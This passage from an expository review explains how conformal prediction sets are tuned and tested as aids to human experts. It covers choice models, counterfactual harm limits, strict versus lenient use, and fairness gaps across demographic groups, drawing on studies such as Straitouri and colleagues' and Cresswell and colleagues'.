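In their 2022 paper, Straitouri and colleagues chose the error level α with a model of how the expert picks from a set. They start from the expert's confusion matrix, a table that shows how often the expert gives each answer for each true label. Let C(y, y′) be the share of cases with true label y that the expert labels y′ when choosing among all the labels. If the set S contains y, the model predicts that the expert will choose it with probability

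C(y, y) / Σ C(y, y′),

where the sum runs over the labels y′ in S. The calculation of 0.6/0.8 above uses this formula.

The formula is a version of the multinomial logit, a common model of choice in economics. It assumes that removing some options doesn't change how strongly a person prefers one remaining option to another. Experiments on human choice have often contradicted that assumption. A doctor who mistakes eczema for ringworm, for example, may have noticed that the rash has a sharp edge. If the set doesn't include ringworm, this doctor might lean towards psoriasis, which also tends to have sharp edges, rather than eczema.

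The search for α is short because m calibration cases allow only m different cut-offs. The method tries each cut-off on a second batch of labelled cases, uses the formula to estimate how often the expert would be right, and keeps the one with the highest estimate. With 1,500 cases in the second batch, the proof guarantees with 90% probability that the chosen α gives an accuracy within about 11 percentage points of the best possible. This guarantee is loose and assumes that the choice model is correct. In simulations, the chosen α performed almost as well as the best one.

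Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, using the online workers' recorded answers to build the confusion matrix. The table shows the results for three networks. The workers were right 94.7% of the time on their own.

| Network | Network alone | Expert with the best top-k list | Expert with fitted sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 92.8% | 96.7% | 98.7% |
| PreResNet-110 | 94.4% | 97.2% | 98.9% |
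| DenseNet | 96.4% | 98.0% | 99.0% |

With ResNet-110, the fitted sets reduced a simulated expert's error rate from 5.3% to 1.3%. The same choice model selected α and generated the expert's answers, so the test could not show whether people choose as the model assumes.

In the choice model, the expert's mistakes also depend only on the true label, not on the photograph. A photograph of a cat that the network misclassifies is no harder for the simulated expert than any other photograph of a cat. In practice, photographs that are hard for a model are often hard for people too, so the expert can correct fewer of the model's mistakes. Straitouri and colleagues partly allowed for this in another test by using separate confusion matrices for easy, medium and hard photographs. Accuracy with ResNet-110 fell from 98.7% to 98.1%, so the error rate rose by nearly half, but the combination was still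 much more accurate than the network or the workers alone.

They also tested what happens when the assumption about preferences fails badly. In the worst case, every answer the expert would have given outside the set became a wrong answer inside it. The expert still did better with the sets than without them, because many sets contained only the correct label.

In simulations with synthetic data and ten labels, an expert and a classifier that were each right 50% of the time reached 68% accuracy together. An expert who was right 90% of the time did no better or worse with the help of a classifier that was right 30% of the time. The method protects a good expert from a poor classifier by choosing a small α, which makes the prediction sets large.

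### Learning the error level from real answers

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, dropped the choice model and set out to find the best α from the answers of people using the system. One answer can show what would have happened under many other values of α, so their method needs far fewer trials than testing every value separately on many cases. With 120 calibration cases there are 120 values to test, and people make more mistakes during trials of a poor value.

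It relies on an assumption called counterfactual monotonicity. If a person picks the true answer from a set, they would also have picked it if some of the wrong answers had been removed.

Suppose the patient in the rash photograph has psoriasis, and the doctor sees a set of the model's top three diagnoses. Lowering α adds diagnoses in the order the model ranks them, so the possible sets are nested. The table shows what we can infer about the other sets from the doctor's answer.

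| Set | If the doctor answers psoriasis | If the doctor answers something else |
|---|---|---|
| Eczema | wrong | wrong |
| Eczema, psoriasis | right | unknown |
| Eczema, psoriasis, ringworm (shown) | right | wrong |
| Top four | unknown | wrong |
| All five | unknown | wrong |

The result for eczema alone doesn't depend on the assumption, because nobody can choose psoriasis from a set that lacks it.

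The algorithm shows each case with the middle value of α among those still unsettled, so each answer settles the result for about half of them. With 120 values, it takes about seven answers to get one result for every value, instead of 120 if each value needed its own trial. After each such round, the algorithm calculates the share of right answers for every value, with a margin of error. It eliminates any value whose highest plausible accuracy is below the lowest plausible accuracy of another value, and starts a new round with the rest.

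Regret here is the expected number of right answers the search loses by not using the best α from the start. After t of T planned cases, the upper limit on regret for ordinary elimination grows in proportion to √(m t log T). Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez proved a limit proportional to √(t log m log T) for their version, which replaces m with its logarithm. With m = 120, √m is about 11 and √(log₂ m) is about 2.6.

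The search still needs many answers to separate values that are close together. After 1,080 cases, the algorithm's margin of error for each value is at least 11 points, so it can eliminate only values that appear at least 22 points worse than another. A related algorithm keeps every value and always tries the one with the highest plausible accuracy. It lost fewer right answers in the researchers' tests, though they had no proof of a limit on its regret. Both algorithms need the true answer after each case, which a clinic might get weeks later or never.

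### A study of 2,751 people

To test the method, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people recruited online, who were not trained professionals. The task used 1,200 photographs of animals, vehicles and household objects in 16 categories, all heavily distorted with noise. The classifier was VGG-19, a 2014 network design. The researchers used 120 of the photographs for calibration, and on the other 1,080 the classifier was right 84.8% of the time. People choosing among all 16 categories were right 76.0% of the time.

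The researchers collected answers for every set that the system could produce for each photograph, from the top label alone to all 16. They could then calculate accuracy for any α by looking up the answers to the corresponding sets, and replay the search algorithms many times without recruiting more people. But with this design, participants may never have worked for long with one system at a fixed α, so the study shows little about how people adapt to a system as they learn how reliable it is.

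The paper shows the accuracy at the best α only on a graph. Straitouri and colleagues later cite the study as an example of complementarity, which would mean that people using the best sets exceeded the classifier's 84.8% accuracy. The choice model gives a rough upper limit. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) applied it to photographs with the same amount of noise and got 91.9% at the best α. Compared with the answers from this study, the model's predictions tended to overestimate people's accuracy. The true figure is therefore probably between 85% and 92%.

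The choice model is probably too optimistic because it gives the simulated expert the same chance of recognising a dog in every photograph of a dog, while the real participants were looking at the same noisy image as the classifier. Even so, accuracy rose and fell with α in much the same way for simulated and real people, so the choice model may be a reasonable guide to which α to use, even if it overstates how much the sets will help. In this study, though, the values of α that the search algorithms learned from real answers gave higher accuracy than the value from the 2022 method.

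Counterfactual monotonicity can't be tested, because nobody can answer the same question twice as if for the first time. The researchers tested a weaker version, that people are on average more likely to find the true answer in a smaller set that contains it. This was true for photographs that were not too easy, among both more and less accurate participants. They also shuffled the recorded right and wrong answers between sets of different sizes to break the assumption. Even when they shuffled the answers for every photograph, the α found by the better algorithm led to accuracy only 3.8% lower than the best α did.

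### Strict and lenient use compared

The study also compared strict use with lenient use, which added an "Other" option for labels outside the set. If a set was empty, participants in both versions could choose from all 16 labels.

Strict use gave higher accuracy at every value of α worth using, because sets with high coverage seldom omit the correct answer. Lenient use lets people be right when the answer is missing, but it far more often gives them a chance to leave a good set by mistake.

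Suppose 1,000 sets have 95% coverage, so 950 contain the true answer and 50 lack it. If people using "Other" find the true answer in 15 of the 50, lenient use gains 15 right answers. But if they also leave 25 of the 950, and would have got 20 of those right by staying, lenient use loses 20 and is worse overall. The option is worth having only if people are very selective about using it.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez offer a similar explanation. Under lenient use, cases where people answered wrongly although the set contained the true answer outnumbered cases where they found a true answer that the set lacked. That comparison doesn't fully isolate the harm from free choice, because some of the wrong answers must have come from inside the set, and strict use would not have prevented those. The direct comparison of accuracy is better evidence, though it covers only one task and one classifier.

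This result is consistent with the benefits Cresswell and colleagues found under lenient use, because they compared lenient use with no help. This study suggests that their participants might have done better still if the system had required them to choose from the sets. The size of any gain is harder to estimate, because participants in that trial already chose from the sets almost as often as the sets contained the right answer.

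### Experts who know something the model doesn't

As in the earlier trials, the participants had no information that the model lacked. They were also likely to do poorly when the set left out the true answer, because a photograph so noisy that the classifier gets it wrong is often hard for people too.

For a doctor who knows that the patient with the rash has recently taken an antibiotic, drug rash is the most likely diagnosis, and eczema and psoriasis together have a probability of only 0.51. If the set contains only eczema and psoriasis, even a doctor who never confused the two would be right for only about half of such patients under strict use.

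In the example with 1,000 sets, suppose doctors' extra knowledge lets them find the true answer in 35 of the 50 cases where the set lacks it. If they still lose 20 right answers by choosing outside sets that contain the true one, lenient use gives 15 more right answers than strict use. The advantage of strict use therefore depends on how often experts are right when they choose an answer outside the set.

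Fitting α to the doctors would provide some protection. If strict sets often excluded diagnoses that the doctors would have got right, a search based on their answers should favour a smaller α and longer sets. But the system uses the same cut-off for every patient. A cut-off that included drug rash, at a probability of 0.03, would put all five diagnoses in the set for the rash photograph and make every other patient's set longer too, so the system would protect the doctor's knowledge mainly by giving less help.

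Hullman and colleagues warn that settings such as α, if fitted only to maximise experts' performance, may be fragile when the task or the group of experts changes slightly. They add that organisations often keep people involved because they can adapt when conditions change. Strict use removes some of that flexibility. For example, a doctor under strict use cannot report a new disease that isn't among the model's labels.

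Straitouri and colleagues, who support strict use, compare it to the automatic systems that stop pilots from taking certain actions, and say in the 2022 paper that an expert should still be able to switch the system off in extreme circumstances. A clinic could let doctors choose a diagnosis outside the set only if they recorded a fact that was missing from the model's input. This might prevent many careless choices while still allowing the diagnosis of drug rash, but the 2,751-person study did not test such a rule. Even a well-fitted strict system will sometimes exclude the correct answer when the expert would have chosen it alone. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies this problem.

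### Sets that skip the model's top answer

Changing α makes a conformal set larger or smaller, but the usual scores always add labels in the order the model ranks them. De Toni and colleagues showed that the best set for an expert may need to skip a higher-ranked label and include a lower-ranked one.

Suppose a photograph has three possible diagnoses, and the model correctly gives eczema a probability of 0.40, psoriasis 0.35 and ringworm 0.25. The doctor never confuses psoriasis with ringworm but mistakes either of them for eczema 40% of the time. If the patient has eczema, the doctor is equally likely to give any of the three answers. The table shows how often the doctor would be right with each set, according to the choice model.

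| Set | Doctor right |
|---|---|
| Eczema | 40% |
| Eczema, psoriasis | 41% |
| All three | 49% |
| Psoriasis, ringworm | 60% |

No choice of α can produce the best set, which leaves out the most likely diagnosis. When this set contains the true diagnosis, the doctor is certain to choose it, because the set excludes the only diagnosis that causes confusion.

The example also shows why maximising average accuracy can be questionable. 40% of patients with photographs like this one have eczema, and under strict use the doctor would misdiagnose all of them. A clinic might reasonably prefer the full list even though it leads to more mistakes overall.

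Finding the best set is hard because the number of possible sets doubles with every added label. Five labels allow 31 non-empty sets, 16 allow 65,535 and 50 allow about 10¹⁵. De Toni and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method can solve every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Their proof uses a network in which each label is a point and a line joins any two labels that the expert never confuses. If all the labels are equally likely, the best set corresponds to the largest group of points that are all joined to each other, and finding that group is a well-known NP-hard problem.

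It is also hard to guarantee a set that is nearly as good as the best one. With L labels, showing only the model's top answer always gives at least 1/L of the best possible accuracy, because that answer has a probability of at least 1/L. De Toni and colleagues proved that no efficient method can guarantee much better than that in every case, again unless P = NP.

These results concern the worst cases, but a simple method did well in practice. De Toni and colleagues use a greedy algorithm, which makes the best available addition at each step without looking ahead. It considers the model's top label, then the top two, and so on up to the full list. Each time, it starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the label that most improves the expert's predicted accuracy, until it has added all the labels under consideration. It keeps the best set found at any point. The sets it evaluates include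 the top label, the top two and every other set that an ordinary conformal method could produce, so its choice is never worse than theirs according to the choice model.

The number of steps grows with the fourth power of the number of labels. For each photograph, that is about 6 million steps with 50 labels, which is easy for a computer, but about a trillion with the 1,000 labels of ImageNet.

De Toni and colleagues tested the method on the noisy photographs with 16 categories, using simulated experts based on people's recorded mistakes. The table compares the method with the best of four conformal methods, each at its best α.

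| Noise level | Classifier alone | Expert alone | Best conformal sets | Greedy sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| 95 | 89.5% | 85.9% | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| 110 | 85.7% | 77.1% | 91.9% | 92.5% |
| 125 | 79.2% | 60.3% | 86.0% | 87.4% |

In these simulations, both kinds of set improved accuracy by 5 to 27 points over the expert alone, and greedy sets added at most 1.4 points over conformal sets. Most of the benefit therefore came from using well-fitted sets rather than from departing from the model's ranking.

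The gains were larger on invented tasks with weak experts and many labels. On a task with 50 labels, where the classifier was right 70% of the time and the expert 38%, accuracy rose from 73% with the best conformal sets to 82% with greedy ones. On one of the tasks with ten labels, greedy sets were longer on average, but for the labels examined, they were two to three times less likely to contain both the true label and the label that the expert most often mistook for it. A longer set may therefore be more useful than a shorter one if the expert can tell its labels apart more easily.

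The tests favoured the greedy method because it used the exact choice model that generated the expert's answers. With real people, its confusion matrix would contain errors and its predictions would be too optimistic. It would also rely on those predictions more than the 2022 method does, because it uses them to choose every label in every set rather than just a single α. Noorani and colleagues later wrote that the greedy method had improved human accuracy, but no people used the sets in De Toni and colleagues' experiments. The method also lacks the conformal coverage guarantee, although its sets contained the true label about as often as the best conformal sets did.

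### Narrowing a player's actions

The tasks so far in this section involve one answer per case. In the 2025 wildfire experiment, Straitouri and colleagues applied strict use to a series of decisions in which each choice affects the next.

The game takes place on a grid of 100 tiles representing a forest. Some tiles are on fire, and at each step the player puts out one of them. The other fires may spread to neighbouring tiles, more easily where there are more trees. A fire that the player doesn't put out burns out after three steps. The game ends when no fires remain, and the score is the number of healthy tiles left.

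The AI was a neural network trained to estimate how good each action was. The system rescaled these estimates to run from 0 for the worst action to 1 for the best, then let the player choose any action with a value within ε of the best. With ε = 0.10, for example, a player could put out a fire with a value of 0.93 but not one with a value of 0.80. At ε = 0 the AI made practically every decision, and at ε = 1 the player could choose any fire. This method has no conformal guarantee, because ε limits how far an action's estimated value can fall below the highest estimate, not how often the set omits the action that is actually best.

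The system also adds a small random amount to the value of every action except the best one. This makes the player's average result change smoothly as ε changes, so if one value of ε does badly, values very close to it must do badly too. That speeds up the search for the best ε, which tests the middle of each range of values, discards ranges that look poor, splits the others in half and repeats. When the researchers replayed the search on the recorded games, it found the best value with fewer games than a method that tested evenly spaced values equally often.

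The 1,600 participants, recruited online, each played ten games after a short tutorial. The researchers varied ε between games and gave a bonus to the best-scoring 10% of players. Players did best when ε was about 0.1, performing 29.65% better than players with free choice and 2.31% better than the AI alone. The performance measure counts the tiles that catch fire, with slightly less weight on later ones, so players at this ε lost roughly 30% fewer tiles than players with free choice.

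Most of that improvement came from the AI. Based on the two percentages, the AI alone lost about 28% fewer tiles than unaided players, so human choice within the list added only a little. The researchers also picked the best ε from the same games they used to measure its advantage, which tends to exaggerate that advantage. However, the difference from the AI alone was statistically significant, and several other values of ε also beat the AI alone.

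The players achieved this without private information, since the AI also had access to the whole grid. This was probably because the list left them to choose only between options that the AI rated about equally. By the AI's estimate, a mistaken choice would do little harm, and a player who noticed something about the fire's path that the AI had misjudged could do better than the AI. The researchers expect people to be especially valuable when they do have extra information, such as what a doctor learns from talking with a patient, but the game didn't test that.

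The experiment had no lenient version, so it can't show whether players would have done better or worse with the same list as advice. The game is also simple, with fixed rules, and the AI had trained on it. In a real fire, a commander may know that a road is blocked or that a crew is exhausted, and a list that excluded the right action for those conditions could worsen the result by far more than 2%.

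## Cases and groups that do worse with the sets

Prediction sets can raise an expert's average accuracy and still lead the expert to make mistakes they would not have made without the sets. Some groups of patients may also gain little from the sets, even when the average improves.

### Right answers lost to the set

In their 2024 paper on harm, Straitouri and colleagues say a system causes counterfactual harm when an expert who would have been right alone is wrong with it. The measure counts only these losses, so right answers gained in other cases don't offset them.

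Measuring harm requires an assumption, because nobody can observe how an expert does on the same case both with and without the set. Under strict use, where the expert must choose from the set, it is enough to assume counterfactual monotonicity, which means that removing wrong answers never makes a person miss the right one. An expert working alone chooses from the full list, and a set that contains the true answer only removes wrong ones, so an expert who was right alone is still right. If the set lacks the true answer, the expert must be wrong. Harm is therefore the share of cases in which the expert is right alone but the set lacks the true answer. A clinic can calculate this from old cases that doctors diagnosed unaided, before any doctor uses the system.

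The table gives an invented example with 100 patients.

| | Set contains the true diagnosis | Set misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor right alone | 72 | 4 | 76 |
| Doctor wrong alone | 19 | 5 | 24 |
| Total | 91 | 9 | 100 |

The harm is 4%. Suppose the sets also help the doctor reach the right diagnosis in 12 of the 19 cases in the second row. The doctor is then right for 84 patients instead of 76, but 4 patients get a wrong diagnosis because of the system.

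Under the weaker, testable version of monotonicity, people do at least as well on average with a smaller set that contains the true answer. This assumption gives only a range for the harm. In the example, the doctor alone gets 19 of the 91 cases in the first column wrong, and so would get at most 19 of them wrong with the sets. But these need not be the same 19 cases. In the worst case, the doctor would get the original 19 right with the sets and 19 others wrong, so the harm could be anywhere from 4% to 4 + 19 = 23%.

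The upper limit can be far higher than the actual harm. A set containing every diagnosis causes no harm, yet its upper limit in this example would be 24%, the doctor's unaided error rate. With the classifier from the 2,751-person study, Straitouri and colleagues found an upper limit of about 23% at every setting, so under the weaker assumption alone, nobody could have certified that the system caused harm in fewer than 5% of cases.

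### Setting a limit on harm

To enforce a limit, a designer collects n past cases with the true answers and the experts' unaided answers. For each possible cut-off, the designer counts the harmful cases, where the expert was right and the set would have missed the true answer. The strictest acceptable cut-off is the one with the shortest sets for which

(harmful cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit.

Any cut-off that gives larger sets is also acceptable, because adding answers to a set can only reduce this count. The extra 1 counts the next case as if it were harmful. The method is a version of conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction from missed answers to other kinds of loss. Like the coverage guarantee, this guarantee holds on average, and it depends on counterfactual monotonicity.

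With 120 past cases and a limit of 5%, the designer can accept five harmful cases, since (5 + 1)/(120 + 1) is just under 5%. With a limit of 1%, the designer can accept none in 120 past cases and nine in 1,000.

Straitouri and colleagues tested the procedure on the noisy photographs in 16 categories, using recorded answers from members of the public. Every system that ever removed an answer from the list caused some harm. Systems with higher coverage had longer sets and caused less harm. A 1% limit usually kept the harm below 1%, but it ruled out the most accurate settings, partly because there were few calibration cases. With more cases, the procedure more often accepted settings with harm close to 1%, which were the most accurate ones. On less noisy photographs, there was almost no conflict between accuracy and harm.

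These results suggest that a designer with plenty of data can avoid most harm without giving up much accuracy, at least on this task. But the measure weights all mistakes equally, so a missed melanoma counts the same as a missed wart. The limit also applies to all cases together, and Straitouri and colleagues warn that harm could fall mostly on one demographic group.

### Unequal help for different groups

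The second trial led by Cresswell tested whether sets help some groups more than others. The groups were the people in the photographs, biographies and voice recordings, not the online participants. Cresswell and colleagues assigned 50 participants to each kind of help for each task, and each participant judged 50 cases.

The trial included equal-coverage sets as well as ordinary conformal sets and sets based on a simple probability threshold. Equal-coverage sets use a separate cut-off for each group, computed from that group's calibration cases, so that they contain the right answer about 90% of the time in every group. Many researchers had treated equal coverage as the standard for fair prediction sets.

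The table shows the odds ratios for correct answers, compared with no help. A value below 1 means people did worse with the sets.

| Task and group | Simple threshold | Ordinary conformal sets | Equal-coverage sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs: younger people | 1.19 | 1.34 | 1.37 |
| Photographs: middle-aged people | 1.12 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Photographs: older people | 1.17 | 1.08 | 0.91 |
| Photographs: age unknown | 1.07 | 1.06 | 0.91 |
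| Biographies: women | 1.91 | 1.46 | 1.91 |
| Biographies: men | 1.42 | 1.63 | 1.44 |
| Voices: women | 1.32 | 1.34 | 1.43 |
| Voices: men | 1.30 | 1.36 | 1.12 |

Ordinary sets helped participants about equally on women's and men's voices, but equal-coverage sets helped them much more on women's voices. Equal-coverage sets appear to have made participants less accurate on photographs of older people. If people were right 60% of the time without help, an odds ratio of 0.91 would reduce that to about 58%. But neither of the two odds ratios below 1 was statistically significant, partly because only 91 of the 1,400 test photographs showed older people.

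Cresswell and colleagues measure the inequality by dividing the odds ratio of the group that gained most by that of the group that gained least, so a value of 1 means equal benefit. The next table lists this ratio alongside the largest differences between groups in coverage and in average set length.

| Task | Sets | Coverage gap | Length gap | Benefit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Simple threshold | 5.8 points | 1.10 labels | 1.11 |
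| Photographs | Ordinary | 11.4 points | 0.75 labels | 1.26 |
| Photographs | Equal-coverage | 2.6 points | 3.16 labels | 1.51 |
| Biographies | Simple threshold | 3.3 points | 0.01 labels | 1.34 |
| Biographies | Ordinary | 2.7 points | 0.03 labels | 1.12 |
| Biographies | Equal-coverage | 0.0 points | 0.43 labels | 1.33 |
| Voices | Simple threshold | 2.8 points | 0.12 labels | 1.02 |
| Voices | Ordinary | 3.9 points | 0.07 labels | 1.01 |
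| Voices | Equal-coverage | 0.6 points | 0.71 labels | 1.28 |

Equal-coverage sets benefited groups more unequally than ordinary sets did in all three tasks, as Cresswell and colleagues had predicted in a registration before the trial. The ratios probably exaggerate the inequality, because they compare the largest and smallest of several uncertain estimates, which would differ by chance even if every group benefited equally. This affects every kind of set, so it doesn't explain why equal-coverage sets did worse than ordinary ones in each task.

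Under this ratio, any unequal gain also counts as unfair, even one that favours a group that was behind. On the photographs, the sets clearly widened an existing gap. Younger people's occupations were already the easiest to identify, both for the model and for unaided participants, and that group also gained most from the sets.

### Why equal coverage can increase inequality

When a model is less accurate for one group, a single cut-off for everyone means that this harder group's sets miss the right answer more often. To raise the group's coverage to 90%, the designer has to loosen the cut-off for that group, which adds labels to its sets. The easier group's coverage is already above 90%, so its cut-off becomes stricter and its sets get shorter. People do best with short sets, especially those with only one label, so the easier group gains and the harder group may lose.

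The change also helps the harder group in one way, because more of its sets contain the right answer. But longer sets can do more harm than this does good, as the invented example below shows. For simplicity, the example assumes that people must choose from the set, although participants in the trial could answer from outside it.

| | Coverage | Average length | Right when the set contains the answer | Right overall |
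|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier group, one cut-off | 95% | 2.0 | 86% | 82% |
| Easier group, equal coverage | 90% | 1.6 | 92% | 83% |
| Harder group, one cut-off | 85% | 2.5 | 80% | 68% |
| Harder group, equal coverage | 90% | 3.4 | 74% | 67% |

The gap between the groups grows from 14 points to 16. This result depends on how well people choose from long sets. If longer sets reduced accuracy only from 80% to 78%, for example, the harder group would be right about 70% of the time and equal coverage would have helped it.

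Cresswell and colleagues also checked whether people relied on the sets more for some groups than for others. Differences in reliance did not match differences in benefit, and the experiment where the benefit was most equal across groups had the largest difference in reliance.

### Equal set lengths as a remedy

Cresswell and colleagues recommend aiming for equal average set lengths, or equal shares of singletons, across groups. In their nine combinations of task and set type, both were associated with more equal benefit among groups. But the trial did not test this remedy directly, because no participant saw sets designed to have equal lengths.

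Set length seems to matter, but it can't fully explain why the sets help some groups more than others. In the biography task, the simple-threshold sets were almost exactly the same length for women and men, yet their benefit was as unequal as that of the equal-coverage sets. On photographs, the simple-threshold sets differed more in length between groups than ordinary sets did, but their benefit was more equal.

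Making set lengths more equal across groups can make coverage less equal. On the photographs, ordinary sets had the smallest length gap and the largest coverage gap, at 11.4 points, and fully equal lengths would probably widen the coverage gap. This is easier to accept when people may answer from outside the set. Under strict use, where they must choose from the set, a coverage gap of 11.4 points would mean about seven more harmful cases per 100 in the worse-covered group if experts could have got 60% of the extra missed cases right alone. The argument for equal lengths comes from a trial of lenient use and may not apply to strict use.

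Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Procedure*, compared more methods by using language models in place of human participants. They used the same three tasks and a fourth, predicting people's income bracket from census data. The models were small or from an earlier generation, such as GPT-4o-mini. Their answers cost as little as $1 for 60,000, whereas the human trial paid its participants £1,500 for 30,000.

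With language models, as with people, equal-coverage sets were less fair than ordinary ones in all three original tasks. But a match in all three would happen by chance one time in eight, and the effect sizes differed greatly. In the voice task, the group that gained most from equal-coverage sets gained 28% more than the other group when people used the sets, and 79% more when the language model did. The language-model results can help in choosing which methods to test on people, but they can't replace those tests.

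Within each of the four tasks, benefit tended to be more equal under methods with smaller length gaps and less equal under methods with smaller coverage gaps. The two findings are related, because reducing one gap generally increased the other.

Liu and colleagues favour a method that clusters answers rather than people. It computes one cut-off for answers that are easy for the model and another for those that are hard, and applies both to every group. In the biography and voice tasks, using two clusters gave the smallest difference in set length between women and men. With many clusters, each had too few calibration cases and the difference grew again. The method helped the language models more than one that directly limits set length, while keeping the benefit fairly equal across groups.

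### Differences hidden inside a group

Equal coverage for women and men overall can still leave large differences within an occupation. *Tilted Mondrian* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined biographies using a separate cut-off for each sex and a 90% coverage target. In the worst case, coverage for women and men in the same occupation differed by 16.1 percentage points.

They reduced this to 9.0 points without retraining the model. Their method slightly raises the conformal scores of whichever sex has higher coverage in an occupation and lowers those of the other, then recomputes the cut-off for each sex. Average set length barely changed. The gap fell most for surgeons, by 7.1 points. The method can't remove every gap, because each sex's overall coverage stays fixed, so a gain in one occupation requires a loss in another. On data from a survey of how people use their time, the worst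 gap rose from 1.0 point to 1.3.

Average set length can mislead in the same way. In an invented example, 80% of women work in occupations that are easy to predict, and 80% of men work in ones that are hard to predict.

| | Easy occupations | Hard occupations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set length for women | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Set length for men | 1.3 | 3.2 | 2.8 |

Women get longer sets than men in both kinds of occupation but shorter ones on average. Equalising the averages by lengthening women's sets would widen the gap within each kind of occupation. Gao and colleagues found such reversals in all their datasets. In the biographies, the comparison within an occupation went against the overall one for 20 combinations of occupation and error level. After they reweighted women and men to have similar mixes of easy and hard cases, only 2 remained. Their study did not have people use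 the sets.

### Rare answers

Prediction sets often miss rare diagnoses because a model usually gives them low probabilities. These misses hardly affect average coverage.

*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* tested ordinary conformal sets on photographs of 1,081 plant species. The sets were designed to include the correct species 90% of the time. They contained only 1.57 species on average, but they missed 421 species in at least half of those species' photographs. Most species had fewer than ten test photographs, so chance may account for some of the 421.

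Computing a separate cut-off for each species solved that problem but produced sets averaging 780 species. A species with too few calibration photographs has to go into every set for its guarantee to hold. Lichen planus, with only eight cases, went into every set in the clinic for the same reason.

The paper proposes dividing the model's probability for each answer by how common that answer is. Suppose half of the clinic's patients have eczema and 1% have drug rash. For the rash photograph, eczema's value is 0.46/0.50 = 0.92 and drug rash's is 0.03/0.01 = 3. Drug rash enters the set before eczema, because the photograph makes it three times as likely as usual, while eczema is slightly less likely than usual. A strict enough cut-off would leave out eczema, the most probable diagnosis. The method reduces coverage of common answers to increase coverage of rare ones, and a calibration set still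 keeps average coverage at 90%.

| Method | Average set length | Species covered at most half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal sets | 1.57 | 421 |
| Probability divided by frequency | 2.57 | 180 |
| Separate cut-off for each species | 780 | 0 |

Adding one more species per set cut the number of badly covered species by more than half. A designer can also give extra weight to particular answers. Doing this for 33 threatened species raised their coverage, made the sets slightly longer and had no visible effect on the coverage of the other species. A hospital could do the same for rare but dangerous diseases.

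In simulations, lists of hundreds of species worked only for users who usually recognise the right one, and real people would tire of such long lists. The method that divides by frequency worked well even for users who pick at random, and it helped most with the species that users had been least likely to identify.

In *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti (2025) used a Google image model to build prediction sets for skin lesions, with an 80% coverage target. They tested the sets on two collections, one mostly from white patients and the other from patients at an Asian medical centre. In the mostly white collection, the right diagnosis was among the two most probable labels in the set for about 80% to 100% of cases in each disease, for both sexes and all three age ranges. In the Asian collection, the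 figure was about 70% to 90%.

The difference may have nothing to do with ethnicity, since the first collection had eight possible diagnoses and the second had twelve, and each had its own classifier. The published text doesn't give coverage by patient group, and no doctors chose from the sets, so the study can't show whether the sets would help all patients equally.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also tried to improve the classifier by training it more often on the diseases it was getting wrong. In the mostly white collection, the share of squamous cell carcinomas it recognised rose from 44% to 71%, but the share for actinic keratosis, a precancerous condition, fell from 58% to 51%. Where such training works, it reduces the difference in accuracy that causes unequal sets, so the designer doesn't have to choose between equal coverage and equal length.

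### Groups that do worse under deferral

Deferral can also affect groups unequally. A higher confidence threshold normally makes a model more accurate on the cases it still answers, but it can make the model less accurate for a minority group. Suppose a model relies on redness to recognise inflamed skin. Redness is harder to see on dark skin, so the model may be confident and wrong for patients with dark skin. The table gives an invented example.

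| | 1,000 patients with light skin | 100 patients with dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| Right when the model answers every case | 90% | 55% |
| Cases answered after adding a threshold | 800 | 50 |
| Right among those cases | 95% | 50% |

Accuracy on the answered cases rises from 87% to 92% over all patients but falls for patients with dark skin. This is because the threshold removes uncertain answers that were often right in their cases and keeps confident ones that were often wrong.

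In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found that deferring more cases tended to widen accuracy gaps between groups on five image and text datasets, and sometimes lowered accuracy for the worst-off group. When they trained models to be about equally accurate for every group before any deferral, deferring cases improved accuracy for all groups.

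Accuracy on the answered cases doesn't count the deferred ones. If a doctor is right on 80% of the deferred cases in the example, final accuracy is 92% for patients with light skin and 65% for patients with dark skin. Patients with dark skin gain ten points over full automation and the others gain two. But if the doctor would be right on 80% of all patients with dark skin, those patients would do better without the model. A rule that compares the model's accuracy with the doctor's for each group would then send every patient with dark skin to the doctor.

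Groups can also differ in how often the model defers. Liu and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Tasar that defers every case whose prediction set doesn't contain exactly one label, and measures the difference in deferral rates between groups. Tasar used random guesses in place of a human decision-maker, so the test could not show which group got better decisions. If deferred cases go to a doctor who is more accurate than the model, the group with more deferrals may get better diagnoses but wait longer for them.

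## Professionals working from lists of possible answers

The people who used prediction sets in the trials so far were members of the public, with little training in the task and only a small bonus at stake. Doctors know more, and their mistakes can injure patients. Several studies have given clinicians lists of possible answers, showing either the model's highest-ranked answers or a probability for every answer. None of those lists had a coverage guarantee, so these studies are only indirect evidence about conformal sets.

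### Gains in accuracy

*Interpreting skin conditions with AI* (Jain and Bui, 2021) describes a randomised study of a Google tool that uses photographs and medical history to list matching skin conditions. Twenty primary-care doctors and 20 nurse practitioners each read about 1,000 stored cases, half with the tool and half without. The cases covered 120 conditions, according to *Race- and Ethnicity-Stratified Analysis of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Tool*, which reports on the same study. The researchers measured how often a clinician's main diagnosis matched that of a panel of three dermatologists.

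In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues recruited 302 people from 41 countries. More than half were board-certified dermatologists, and most of the others were dermatology residents or general practitioners. The participants diagnosed images of pigmented skin lesions, first unaided and then with one of four displays. The most helpful display showed a neural network's probability for each of seven diagnoses.

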